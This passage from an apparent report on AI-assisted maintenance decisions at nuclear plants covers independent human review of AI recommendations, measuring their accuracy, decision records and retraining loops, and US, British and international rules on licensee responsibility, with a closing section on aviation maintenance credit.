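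4. The engineer opens the recommendation, which puts the chance of failure at 4%. Both estimates are below the 7.5% at which repair would become cheaper than deferral in the earlier example. If they had fallen on opposite sides of it, the engineer would have ordered an inspection instead of averaging them.
5. A second engineer spends 15 minutes on the raw evidence, including the new measurements, without seeing either conclusion. This engineer also favours deferral but notices that the bearing came from a new supplier, which the model's training data may not cover. The limit for ending the deferral therefore drops from 82 °C to 78 °C.
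6. The responsible manager reads both judgements and the recommendation, and approves a deferral with a reason, expiry date, monitoring plan and stopping limit. Shift management is told about the limit and can still stop the pump at any time.
7. The plant keeps the locked judgements with the work order until mechanics open the motor and record the as-found condition.

At the current rate of warming, the bearing will reach the new limit in about 26 days, so planners should reserve a crew for then. The review takes about an hour and a half of staff time. Agreement between the first engineer and the software wasn't enough, because both had left out the supplier, which the second engineer raised.

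### Do the checks use up the savings?

Critics of added review can fairly object that plants buy AI to save time, and that busy people end up signing off without checking. The time required depends heavily on whether reviews are graded by the seriousness of the recommendation. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 recommendations a year and spends two minutes on each of 800 minor ones, 20 minutes on each of 150 moderate ones and three hours on each of 50 serious ones. That takes about 227 hours, whereas giving all 1,000 the full three-hour review would take 3,000. If the software saves 1,000 hours of other work, the plant keeps most of that saving with graded review but loses all of it with full review.

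Recording a judgement before seeing the software's classification adds little work only where someone would have examined the evidence anyway. If a committee had to classify every condition report this way, the software would save it almost no time. For routine reports, it makes more sense for the committee to classify only a sample first.

The worry about signatures is harder to answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI's opinion didn't always follow the instructions, even in a one-hour session with a researcher present. Engineers doing the same task for years will find more shortcuts. Some may paste the same first judgement into every review, or open the recommendation on a colleague's screen.

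More signatures won't prevent this. A manager can look for first judgements that never vary or that an engineer entered within seconds of opening the trend data. Planted cases can also test whether the review still catches errors. If a check keeps failing those tests, the plant should redesign it or drop it, because an ineffective check still gives the next person a reason not to look. If no practical check works for a certain kind of deferral, the software shouldn't recommend it.

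## Learning afterwards whether a recommendation was right

The judgements recorded when the plant deferred work on the warm bearing are useful only if someone later compares them with the bearing's actual condition. For most recommendations, such a comparison only partly shows whether the recommendation was right. If a plant repairs a pump because of an alert, nobody can see whether it would have failed without the repair. Pumps left unrepaired are a poor guide to what would have happened to the repaired ones, because engineers usually defer work when the problem looks harmless.

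### One hundred alerts

In an invented example, software flags 100 pumps for worn bearings. The plant repairs 80 of them immediately and defers work on the other 20 until the next outage. Mechanics find worn bearings in 56 of the 80. Two of the deferred pumps fail before the outage because of worn bearings, and when mechanics open the other 18 during the outage, they find worn bearings in four.

The model's precision, meaning the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on what the plant writes down.

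| What counts as a correct alert | Correct alerts | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| The work order closed with the software's diagnosis on it | 80 of 80 repaired | 100% |
| The plant ordered a repair | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Mechanics found a worn bearing during the repair | 56 of 80 repaired | 70% |
| The same, or a deferred pump failed | 58 of 100 | 58% |
| Mechanics found a worn bearing, with every deferred pump opened too | 62 of 100 | 62% |
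| The pump failed | 2 of 100 | 2% |

The 62% is the best measure of whether the bearings were worn, but the plant can't use it to work out how many pumps would have failed before the outage if nobody had acted. Two did fail, and the 56 worn bearings that mechanics replaced might all have failed or all lasted, so the total could be anywhere from 2 to 58. Two of the six worn bearings in the deferred pumps failed, and at that rate about 19 of the 56 would have failed. That estimate is unreliable because six is a very small sample and engineers chose to defer the pumps that looked the least serious.

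*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) estimates the effect of maintenance from past records. This requires overlap, meaning that similar machines must have received different amounts of maintenance. A plant that repairs every pump with a high score and defers every pump with a low one has no such machines to compare, and collecting more records under the same policy won't help. Scheduling accidents sometimes make a comparison possible, for instance when a spare part arrives three weeks late and delays a repair. A plant could also choose at random which alerts to act on, but only for equipment whose failure is cheap and harmless.

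Plant records contain many repairs and few failures, but researchers often work with the opposite kind of data. A standard NASA dataset of simulated engines, for example, follows each engine until it fails and includes no maintenance, so *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) had to assume the effect of an overhaul.

A pump repaired on day 30 still provides some information, because it lasted at least 30 days. Statisticians call this a censored lifetime. Standard supervised learning handles such incomplete lifetimes badly, so *SurvCF(t)* (2026) points to survival methods, which can use them. Many of these methods assume that the timing of a repair is unrelated to how close the pump was to failing. Repairs prompted by alerts break that assumption, and they break it more as the alerts get better.

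### Grading what mechanics find

As-found records can describe the condition of the part instead of just noting "repair completed." A yes-or-no entry would leave out much of the useful detail, because nearly every bearing that has run for years shows some wear. A plant could use four grades: no defect, wear within limits, wear beyond the replacement limit, and close to failure. It should record separately whether the defect was the one the software named. Like the engineer, the mechanic should assess the part before seeing the software's diagnosis.

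A railway study shows how much a detector's precision depends on what counts as a correct alarm. In 2002, an acoustic detector beside the track flagged 186 freight-car bearings, and inspectors dismantled and examined each one. TTCI (2003), a subsidiary of the Association of American Railroads, reported that 180 of them, or 97%, had at least one defect serious enough for a workshop to reject the part. Only five showed signs of heat, so precision would be about 3% if an alarm were correct only when the bearing had begun to overheat. That would be an unfair test of a detector designed to find defects before they produce heat, but a railway deciding whether to stop a train needs to know that the 97% refers to defects a workshop would reject, not to overheating.

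TTCI had developed the detector and owned its trademark, but railroads and bearing manufacturers took part in the inspections, which makes the result more credible than TTCI's word alone. The study included only flagged bearings, so it couldn't show how many defective ones the detector missed. TTCI mentions that the bearing at the other end of the axle was sometimes defective too, which suggests that defects were not rare in neighbouring bearings.

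Checking for faults the software missed takes fairly little extra work because a plant still opens some pumps on a fixed schedule. If mechanics also grade the parts from those pumps, engineers can look up what the software showed at the time. At 20 minutes per pump, recording would take about 33 hours for 100 pumps.

Ordinary inspections can also miss defects. Railway Age's *Using Technology to Improve Bearing Reconditioning* describes how the research company MxV Rail rescanned 192 outer bearing rings and found signs of cracks in seven that a normal workshop inspection had not detected. A "no defect found" entry therefore shouldn't automatically count as a false alarm.

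### Retained parts and deferred work

MxV Rail could learn this because it still had the rings. It then reassembled the seven suspect rings and eight others with new rollers for rig tests of up to 240,000 miles, with inspections every 60,000 miles. Such tests come close to showing what the as-found record can't, because a removed part can continue towards failure without endangering anyone. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, sponsored an older test that put bearings withdrawn for overheating back into service on a special test train. The bearing that heated fastest warmed by 12.8 degrees a minute. Rig and test-train results still depend on how closely the load matches normal service.

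Laboratories can also learn from material that a workshop would throw away. In a later project for the Federal Railroad Administration, researchers found that grease from water-damaged bearings contained a different amount of iron debris than grease from bearings in which inspectors had found no defect. A nuclear plant can't keep everything it removes, especially contaminated material, but it could keep parts for a year whenever the engineer disagreed with the software's recommendation or the mechanic found a different fault from the one predicted.

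Deferred work needs a similar follow-up. When a deferral expires, the mechanic should grade the part's condition even if the pump ran perfectly, because a list of failures won't show whether a bearing barely lasted until the outage or had years left. Alerts that an engineer dismissed need follow-up too. Otherwise they drop out of the records, and the plant loses its best chance of finding advice it wrongly rejected.

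### Published checks in the field

In the closest nuclear example, Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark ran a neural network on ten months of past data from one feedwater pump at a US plant (*Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, 2023). Staff had discovered the pump's failing bearing on a routine round, and the repair led to an unplanned outage less than a month before a planned one. The model would have given a steady warning two days and 18 hours before staff noticed.

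The system raised 13 groups of alerts, and plant experts matched every one to a documented event, so the paper reports 13 true detections and no false ones. Four came from manual adjustments of the oxygen level in the water, which the paper counts as late detections with no practical use. Three came from faulty vibration sensors or their power supply. A maintenance manager who wants to know about sensor faults as well as pump problems would therefore count nine of the 13 groups as useful (69%), and one who wants only pump problems would count six (46%).

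The hourly results depend just as much on definitions. The model correctly flagged 750 abnormal hours. That was 75% of all abnormal hours if the researchers dated the trouble from its first brief sign, but 85% if they required signs to last four hours. They set those dates partly from trends in the same vibration sensor data the model used, so the check wasn't fully independent.

Testing on old data had the advantage that nobody had acted on the alerts, so repairs prompted by them couldn't hide the outcome. But the test included only one pump failure. Two of the three researchers worked for GE, which developed the model, and the third worked for Constellation, which operates the plant. They describe the work as a proof of concept, far from deployment.

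Bristow Helicopters tested similar software in service on its Super Puma fleet in two trials, in 2006 and 2008. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), a paper from the British aviation regulator, the CAA, concludes that the software's machine-learning alerts detected faults better than the existing system and that fewer of them were false. GE Aviation built the software and prepared the report behind the paper. In the second trial it also told Bristow which anomalies to follow up, so it influenced which alerts were checked. Regulators and oil industry bodies paid for the research.

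The same paper reports that little information came back from the workshops that repaired the gearboxes, so the developers had to assume that their historical data contained unknown faults. In one example from 2002, engineers found a large crack in a gearbox after the existing monitoring system had raised no alert. They opened the gearbox only because a second crack happened to shed a metal chip.

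The figures least favourable to trackside temperature detectors come from researchers developing a sensor to replace them. In *Defect detection in freight railcar tapered-roller bearings using vibration techniques*, Tarawneh, Montalvo and Wilson (2021) cite data from the manufacturer Amsted Rail showing that about 40% of bearings removed from service between 2001 and 2007 had no discernible defect. They blame railways' use of simple statistics to pick out bearings that run warmer than average. They also report that the detectors missed 124 severely defective bearings from 2010 to 2018, of which 117 caused derailments. The true proportion of missed bearings that cause derailments may be lower, because investigators find the ones that do, while many others probably go to the workshop without anyone recording a miss.

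None of these checks establishes how accurate AI maintenance alerts are at nuclear plants in daily use. A convincing study would be run by someone other than the developer, and would grade parts from both flagged and unflagged pumps and follow up the deferred work. EPRI Journal reports that AI used to screen inspection data flagged about 3% of the data in field trials. This figure measures how much analysts had left to read, not how many of the flagged areas contained flaws.

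### The decision record

A later reviewer has to know what the engineer saw at the time, because a warm bearing looks like an obvious warning after a failure and people's memories are unreliable, as Mosier's pilots showed. The table shows the records a plant could keep about the warm bearing. Its figures come from the earlier deferral, and the other details are invented.

| Item | Entry for the warm bearing | Use in a later review |
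|---|---|---|
| Model version | Bearing model 3.2, with its alert threshold | Keeps results from different versions apart |
| Inputs | A stored copy of the readings, with sensor names and times | Reveals a bad sensor and lets engineers rerun the model |
| Output and confidence as displayed | "Defer, 4% chance of failure before outage" | Allows a calibration check |
| Reviewer's own judgement | "Early bearing wear, 6%", locked before the advice was opened | Shows whether the advice changed the engineer's mind |
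| Reasons | Normal vibration, temperature confirmed with a portable thermometer | Can be checked against stored data |
| Approver | The responsible manager's name and the time | Shows who accepted the risk, and on what information |
| Expiry | Start of the outage, or 78 °C | Shows whether anyone let the deferral drift |
| Outcome | As-found grade, date, and whether the fault matched | Completes the comparison |

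The plant should save the figure shown on the screen, because a newer version of the model may calculate a different one from the same readings. If the screen showed only a green light, the plant should record that.

One outcome can't show whether the engineer's 6% or the software's 4% was the better estimate, because the bearing will most likely survive either way. Distinguishing the two risks would take roughly 700 comparable deferrals. Pooling records from many pumps works only if every site uses the same grades.

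### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Many plants will find it easier to count overrides, the recommendations that reviewers reject, than to find out whether each recommendation was right. A fall in overrides could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Suppose an engineer rejects 5% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones (these figures are invented). The same number of recommendations would then produce fewer overrides if more of them were right, even if the engineer checked just as carefully.

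| For every 1,000 recommendations | Wrong advice given | Share of wrong advice rejected | Overrides | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 85 | 60 |
| Second year, better model | 40 | 40% | 64 | 24 |
| Second year, less careful engineer | 100 | 19% | 64 | 81 |

The override rate falls from 8.5% to 6.4% in both versions of the second year, but the amount of wrong advice accepted falls by more than half in one and rises by a third in the other. The rate could also fall because the software began requiring a comment for each rejection, or because most of that year's faults were easy. Either as-found grades or planted cases can be used to distinguish these explanations.

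The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) recommends testing performance periodically and having experts from several disciplines review it. For pump diagnosis, those experts should include the mechanics, because they know when a bearing listed as replaced on a work order had nothing wrong with it.

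### Retraining on records the AI has shaped

Developers may retrain a model on the plant's newest work orders, which the model's earlier advice can distort. Suppose it diagnoses bearing wear in 100 pumps and is right about 70, while the other 30 have blocked coolers. If planners copy the diagnosis into every work order and nobody corrects the 30 errors, the next version learns from 100 examples labelled as bearing wear. A calibration check against the same work orders would also count all 100 diagnoses as correct.

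Successful repairs can mislead a model in another way. If the plant replaces nearly every warm bearing before it fails, its records will contain many cases of a warm bearing followed by months of trouble-free running. A model trained to predict failure from temperature alone could then predict that warm bearings are less likely to fail. Developers can avoid this by including the replacements in the data and treating each one as the end of the old bearing's life.

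The IAEA warns that models that train themselves can fall into a reinforcement loop, and suggests involving a quality assurance group or the responsible department in the process. EPRI's inspection model doesn't learn by itself after deployment, which prevents an unnoticed loop, but people could still retrain it on poor labels. Every label should therefore show whether it came from a mechanic's inspection, an engineer's judgement or the software. Developers should also keep a test set of cases that people graded without seeing the AI's answer, and never train the model on it.

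### When the plant or the model changes

A good track record applies only to the model, sensors and machine that produced it. Saxena and colleagues assumed that a model trained within the previous six to eight months was still current, unless maintenance or an upgrade had changed the plant. That exception matters because maintenance can change the readings, and in the helicopter data it often caused a sudden step in some vibration measurements. A model also needs to be checked again before it is used on another pump, even an identical one. The GE team listed trying its model on a second pump as future work.

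Staff changes can affect a model's accuracy as much as equipment changes can. The IAEA gives the example of a model that sorts condition reports and becomes less accurate as staff leave and their replacements write differently. No work order would record that change, so only regular testing would detect it.

Before a new version goes live, engineers can run it on the stored inputs from past decisions and compare its answers with the as-found grades. The new version then needs a silent trial alongside the old one, an approach the IAEA also favours for new AI. Replaying old cases takes little time, but the set has to include the faults that the old version missed. If the set contains only pumps that the old version flagged, a new version that misses the same faults will appear to have missed none.

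## Who is legally responsible in a nuclear plant

A nuclear regulator will look first to the licensee, the organisation that holds the plant's operating licence, even though the decision record for the warm bearing names the manager who approved the deferral. British regulators call the licensee the dutyholder. It remains responsible for safety even if it buys its diagnoses from a software vendor or pays a contractor to monitor its pumps.

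### The licensee's prime responsibility

The IAEA published its Fundamental Safety Principles in 2006 as the top level of its safety standards. Under the first principle, whoever runs the facility that creates the radiation risk has prime responsibility for safety, and a licensee cannot delegate it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that the United States and Britain have joined, obliges governments to make sure licence holders bear this responsibility.

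Under US quality assurance rules, a licensee may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) applies the same principle to AI. Dutyholders may want to pass some governance tasks to suppliers, but they remain legally accountable. An AI model can't be legally accountable because it isn't a legal person and can't hold a licence.

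The principle determines which organisation is accountable to the regulator. It does not determine whether a particular engineer acted wrongly or who pays for a ruined pump.

ONR also expects a dutyholder to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to judge what it buys. For AI, that means understanding how the software fails and whether it suits the job. ONR concedes that these skills are scarce in the nuclear sector. It also warns that asking a vendor for evidence about its model or training data may lead to intellectual property disputes. A dutyholder that can't find out whether the training data included diffuser faults would struggle to account for a missed one, so it should agree on access to such evidence before signing the contract.

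### US rules during the 2026 reforms

The US rules are under revision. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed changes to reactor licensing and oversight that it called its most comprehensive update in decades (NRC, 2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

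A second proposal followed in September. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that it would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. According to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026), it would amend the regulations on operators' licences and how suppliers report defects, among others. The NRC expects to finish it by the end of March 2027.

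Neither proposal has legal force yet, but in autumn 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets licence applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the order. The long-standing maintenance requirements therefore appear to remain in force, though a plant should check the current text before relying on them.

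### The maintenance rule

The Maintenance Rule (section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations) covers safety-related equipment and some other equipment, including machines whose failure could trip the reactor, such as many circulating water pumps. The licensee must either monitor this equipment against its own goals or show that preventive maintenance keeps the equipment working well. At least every 24 months, the licensee must review the results and balance the failures that maintenance prevents against the time equipment is out of service for maintenance.

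An engineer can use a model's prediction that a pump is healthy as evidence of its condition, but the licensee must still account for past failures and correct poor performance. An engineer who wants to drop a scheduled overhaul because of the prediction is changing the maintenance programme the licensee relies on, and should record why the new programme will still work.

The rule requires the added risk of maintenance to be assessed and managed before the work begins, even for a test or inspection. It doesn't require an immediate repair when the model predicts that the pump is failing. An engineer convinced by a 90% alert still has to wait until someone has checked what other equipment is out of service.

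The rule requires a risk assessment before maintenance work, but not before each decision to postpone it, even though postponing work needs stronger evidence than doing it. Other rules partly cover postponements for safety-related equipment.

### Quality assurance

The quality assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50 apply to work that affects safety-related functions. They require a licensee to identify and correct defects promptly. If a defect is serious, the licensee must also find the cause and keep the defect from recurring.

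If a model flags an auxiliary feedwater pump as failing, the alert doesn't establish a defect, because a bad sensor could have caused it. But an engineer who finds the alert credible should write a condition report the same day, because dismissing an alert without recording it will look bad if the pump later fails. A "healthy" result doesn't close an existing report. If an operator has heard the pump grinding, the report should stay open until somebody has explained the noise.

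Appendix B can also apply to the software. If a plant uses a model's output to accept a safety-related part or to justify leaving one in service, it should expect to have to show that it controlled the software's purchase, testing and later changes. The requirements are usually much lighter for a program that only advises on circulating water pumps.

The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes a voluntary alternative called Appendix T. It would match quality checks to the safety importance of the equipment and, where appropriate, remove the NRC's oversight of suppliers. A licensee buying AI under Appendix T might be the only party checking the vendor's work. The NRC would also have fewer people to notice a mistake. FedScoop reports that the agency has lost more staff than normal, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional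 hearing in May that it had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

### Change control

Section 50.59 determines when a licensee may change the plant or its procedures without prior NRC approval. Replacing a worn bearing with an identical one is ordinary maintenance and doesn't need a 50.59 evaluation. Replacing it with a different design may need one, and so may changing a procedure described in the plant's safety analysis report. If the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction, or meets any of six other criteria, the licensee must apply for a licence amendment.

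An engineer has to check whether section 50.59 applies before replacing an inspection described in the safety analysis with a model's prediction that the equipment is healthy. If the model predicts that the equipment is failing, repairing it to its original condition is straightforward, but a workaround may not be. For example, running a pump at lower flow to spare its bearing changes how the plant would respond in an accident.

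The July proposal would loosen this rule in two ways. Licensees could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some analysis methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for verifying models and measuring their uncertainty. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC as saying that this would enable "licensee-led evaluations". A misread probability could then do more damage, because it could help to justify a permanent change to the plant. In the earlier feedwater example, a similar mistake, entering the displayed 90% in the risk model, cut the break-even time for a repair from 65 days to 11.

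### Technical specifications and operability

The technical specifications are part of the plant's licence. They list the equipment that must work, how long operators may run the reactor without it, and the tests that show it still works. If a test is due on the auxiliary feedwater pump, the plant must still do it even if an AI model predicts that the pump is healthy. If the pump fails the test, it doesn't meet the licence requirement, regardless of the prediction.

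When an AI system predicts that equipment is failing, the engineer should tell shift management as soon as the evidence is credible, without waiting for a complete diagnosis, so that shift management can make the operability determination. Under the NRC's guidance to its inspectors, this determination depends on whether there is a reasonable expectation that the equipment can perform its specified safety function. If there isn't, the time limits in the licence apply.

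The guidance sets no percentage for a reasonable expectation, so a display that reads "96% healthy" can't settle the determination. The guidance also rules out arguing that an accident is unlikely, because the determination is about whether the pump would work if one happened. The pump must also keep running for as long as the accident requires. In a hypothetical case, a worn bearing survives a 30-minute monthly test but seizes after ten hours of emergency running.

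Models are weak at predicting whether standby equipment will work in an accident. An auxiliary feedwater pump, for example, stands idle most of the time, so its records contain few hours of operation and probably none under accident conditions. The prediction can help shift management decide what to check, but an engineer who cites it as proof of operability is probably extrapolating beyond the data.

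### The authority of licensed operators

Only licensed operators may work the reactor's controls. Anyone who operates other equipment that could change the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. This applies, for example, to switching off a circulating water pump if that would force a power reduction. A monitoring engineer or a vendor's support centre must therefore call the control room rather than switch off a failing pump themselves, however urgent the alert. The shift manager may also stop a pump that the AI predicts is healthy.

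In an emergency, US rules let a licensee depart from its licence when that is immediately necessary to protect the public. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The operator may consider AI advice when deciding, but an AI system can't give the approval.

### The NRC's search for gaps

The NRC wrote most of its rules before AI maintenance tools existed, so it commissioned a study of whether the rules still work. The study began in June 2023 and covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC published the study in October 2024, concluding that the framework was "generally sufficient".

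The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the study, found potential gaps in 71 guides, or roughly one in seven. Nuclear Engineering International describes eight categories of gaps. The largest covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, the tasks where maintenance AI is most useful. The guides imply that a person does this work.

The guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation safety tasks, which mirrors underlying NRC requirements. A language model could perhaps draft a report for such a person, but a plant shouldn't assume the model may do the task itself. On training and human factors (the design of work around what people can reliably do), the institute found it unclear whether operators should train only on the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control back to an operator.

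Most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. This makes them flexible enough for AI, which is what the study set out to check. It also means that a plant could comply with many of them without adopting any of the practices that keep a reviewer's judgement independent. The study's finding that the regulations are "generally sufficient" is about whether they can accommodate AI, and it gives little assurance that reviewers will catch the AI's mistakes.

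The institute suggested writing new guides on issues common to many uses of AI, rather than adding a sentence about AI to each existing guide. The NRC later published an AI strategic plan in September 2025 and held a public workshop in September 2026. It is also working with the French regulator and a German technical safety organisation on using language software to classify event reports. These steps may lead to new guidance, but none covers how a plant should act on a maintenance recommendation.

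The NRC's terminology has changed, which affects searches for these documents. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Unless a page indicates otherwise, the new term refers to the same technologies as the old one. A page about "SI-enabled plant monitoring" may well describe an ordinary anomaly detector.

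### Britain's duty to reduce risk

British law sets goals and leaves the dutyholder to show how it meets them. The main goal is to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Under a test from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

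ALARP is stricter than a comparison of expected costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra vibration check costs £1,000 and reduces the expected harm to people by £600. A dutyholder who compared only expected costs would skip the check. Under ALARP, the dutyholder should probably make it, because £1,000 isn't grossly out of proportion to £600, though the law sets no fixed ratio. A "healthy" prediction may lower the estimated benefit of the check, but only as far as the dutyholder can show that the prediction is trustworthy. After a "failing" prediction, the dutyholder must consider every reasonable precaution, including stopping the pump.

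ONR has explored what this means for AI through regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. The 2023 pilot covered two uses, one of which was targeted plant maintenance, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. In findings that ONR published with the Environment Agency, participants concluded that plants should introduce AI in phases and assume a system's training data is no longer adequate when they move the system to a new operation. They also called for users who know the plant's operating limits well enough to decide cautiously when the AI's output is uncertain. In maintenance, caution will often mean inspecting equipment before deciding whether to repair it or defer the repair, because unnecessary repairs carry their own risks.

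The second sandbox, which reported in April 2026, examined weld inspection and nuclear waste. In the weld proposal, AI would sort X-ray images into those it cleared and those showing defects. A qualified radiographer would review the images showing defects that needed action but check the cleared ones only periodically. The target was a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needed action, shown with 95% confidence. A system could meet this target by finding 29 defects out of 29, because a detector with a true rate of 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

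If the AI caught exactly 90% of serious defects, ten of every 100 would end up among the cleared images. A radiographer who rechecked one cleared image in 20 would have only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of those ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The 90% target is the current industry standard, so these misses wouldn't by themselves make the AI worse than existing practice. But the periodic check is a weak safeguard, so the plant needs other protection against a leaking weld, which the proposal includes.

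ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with British regulation, and argued that its goal-setting system accommodates new technology better than rules-based systems do. The NRC, whose rules are far more detailed, also found its own framework broadly adequate. Neither regulator was neutral, since each was judging its own framework. According to a more cautious research report that ONR commissioned, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure could have serious consequences, but many uses are possible if plants combine AI with other technology.

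If a person is supposed to make the final decision, the sandbox report also requires the safety case to consider how relying on AI will affect that person's skills in both the short and long term. A dutyholder that names human review as a safeguard should therefore be able to show that its reviewers can still do the job.

### International principles and the RegLab exercise

In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They recommend building on existing engineering practice, considering human and organisational factors, managing the system throughout its life and documenting the case for its safety. They sort uses by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be, so an AI that advises on circulating water pumps would need very different evidence from one that controls a safety pump. Hansen,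 a technology reporter, notes that the regulators didn't expect countries to adopt the recommendations by consensus.

The IAEA's 2025 guide to deploying AI is similarly general. It recommends periodic testing and review by several kinds of expert. The guide is technical guidance for industry, not a safety standard. When ONR wrote its sandbox report, the IAEA was still preparing a document on the safety and security implications of AI.

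RegLab, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project that brings together regulators, licensees and developers, held a more specific discussion. Its first exercise covered AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data, much like the software monitoring the warm bearing. Participants wrote a mock safety case for a hypothetical system and examined it over two workshops, and their report appeared in 2026.

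Participants in the International RegLab Project concluded that explainability alone isn't enough where the safety stakes are high (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). They wanted defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to harm. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives the example of checking AI output against fixed rules or a physics model. Participants stressed these barriers particularly for AI used to justify running a plant closer to its limits.

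This is expert judgement about a hypothetical system, but it is consistent with the limits of VIPER's explanations. Even a physics model would help little if it used readings from the same faulty thermometer as the AI.

RegLab participants also thought that giving regulators access to live data and plant status would be useful but could shift legal responsibility. If a regulator's screen showed the bearing alert for three weeks and nobody there called the plant, the licensee might argue after a failure that the regulator had accepted the risk. The principle of prime responsibility weighs against that argument, but it would be better for the licensee and regulator to agree in writing beforehand that seeing data doesn't amount to approving a decision. The same agreement makes sense with a vendor whose support centre receives alerts before the plant does.

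### What a vendor may have to pay

In most countries with nuclear liability laws, members of the public would claim against the operator if a wrong AI recommendation contributed to a nuclear accident. International conventions make the operator liable regardless of fault and shield suppliers from such claims. The operator can recover the money from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it or if an individual meant to cause the damage. Britain follows this model. In the United States, people can sue a supplier, but under the Price-Anderson Act the same insurance arrangements cover anyone found liable.

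Under this system, victims do not have to prove whether the software, the engineer or a sensor was at fault. It also removes much of a vendor's financial reason to fear a serious accident, which makes the licensee's own checks more important. US suppliers of safety-related components have a separate duty to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, but software that only advises on other equipment will generally fall outside that duty.

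Who bears an ordinary loss depends mainly on the contract. In the earlier example, a pump failure cost $2 million. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at its yearly fee, say $200,000, the licensee would bear the other $1.8 million even if the vendor admitted that its model was wrong.

### Which texts bind and which advise

| Text | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Binds the governments that have joined it |
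| IAEA Fundamental Safety Principles | Advise governments, which often write them into national law |
| NRC regulations and a plant's technical specifications | Bind the US licensee |
| NRC regulatory guides | Advise; a licensee may propose another way to comply |
| NRC operability guidance | Instructs the agency's inspectors |
| NRC proposals of July and September 2026 | No force until final |
| British safety law and nuclear site licence conditions | Bind the dutyholder |
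| ONR's sandbox reports | Advise; the 2026 report isn't a formal regulatory position |
| 2024 joint principles, IAEA deployment guide and RegLab report | Advise |

An advisory guide becomes binding on a plant if a licence condition requires the plant to follow it. A plant's own procedures can also be binding, because Appendix B requires staff to follow the procedures that govern safety-related work. If a licensee writes "the engineer must record a judgement before opening the recommendation" into such a procedure, that good practice becomes a requirement, and an inspector can ask to see the records.

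## Rules and practice in other critical infrastructure

Nuclear rules mostly leave it to the licensee to make the case for doing less maintenance when a model predicts that equipment is healthy. US aviation has a specific approval for reducing maintenance on this basis. Electricity, gas and water companies have no close equivalent, but some of their maintenance models will soon have to meet European Union (EU) requirements for human oversight.

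### Who releases an aircraft

After maintenance, an airliner can't carry passengers until an authorised person signs a release. In Britain and the EU, a certifying engineer signs a certificate of release to service. At a US airline, the person who signs certifies that the work followed the airline's manual and that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly. The airline remains responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, much as a nuclear licensee is for its plant.

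US airlines must also list the maintenance jobs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and someone other than the mechanic who did the job must inspect it. Only the inspection department's supervisors, or a senior manager in charge of both maintenance and inspection, can overrule the inspector. Other managers therefore can't tell the inspector to pass the work to avoid a late departure. Similar protection would help a nuclear engineer who doubts a maintenance deferral shortly before an outage.

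### How monitoring can replace an inspection

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airlines earn "maintenance credit" for aircraft health monitoring. With this credit, an airline can rely on monitoring data alone to judge whether a system is fit to fly or to change an inspection interval. For example, a mechanic might use a sensor reading instead of opening a panel and testing the part behind it. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) describes one acceptable way to get this credit. It covers health monitoring whether or not the software uses AI.

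1. The company that holds the design approval, usually the manufacturer, gets the monitoring system certified for credit. It starts with how serious a failure of the monitored equipment would be, then sets standards for the data and analysis.
2. The airline notifies the FAA at least 90 days before it intends to use the system for credit. It identifies the aircraft, the intended use of the data and the part of its organisation that will run the programme.
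3. If the FAA is satisfied, it adds an authorisation to the airline's operating conditions.
4. A certificated mechanic or repairman makes each judgement that the equipment is fit to fly.
5. If data are missing, a technician may have to go back to the conventional manual check.

Even when monitoring has credit, it can't replace the second person's inspection of listed jobs. An airline may pay the manufacturer or another company to run the programme, but the airline stays responsible for the results.

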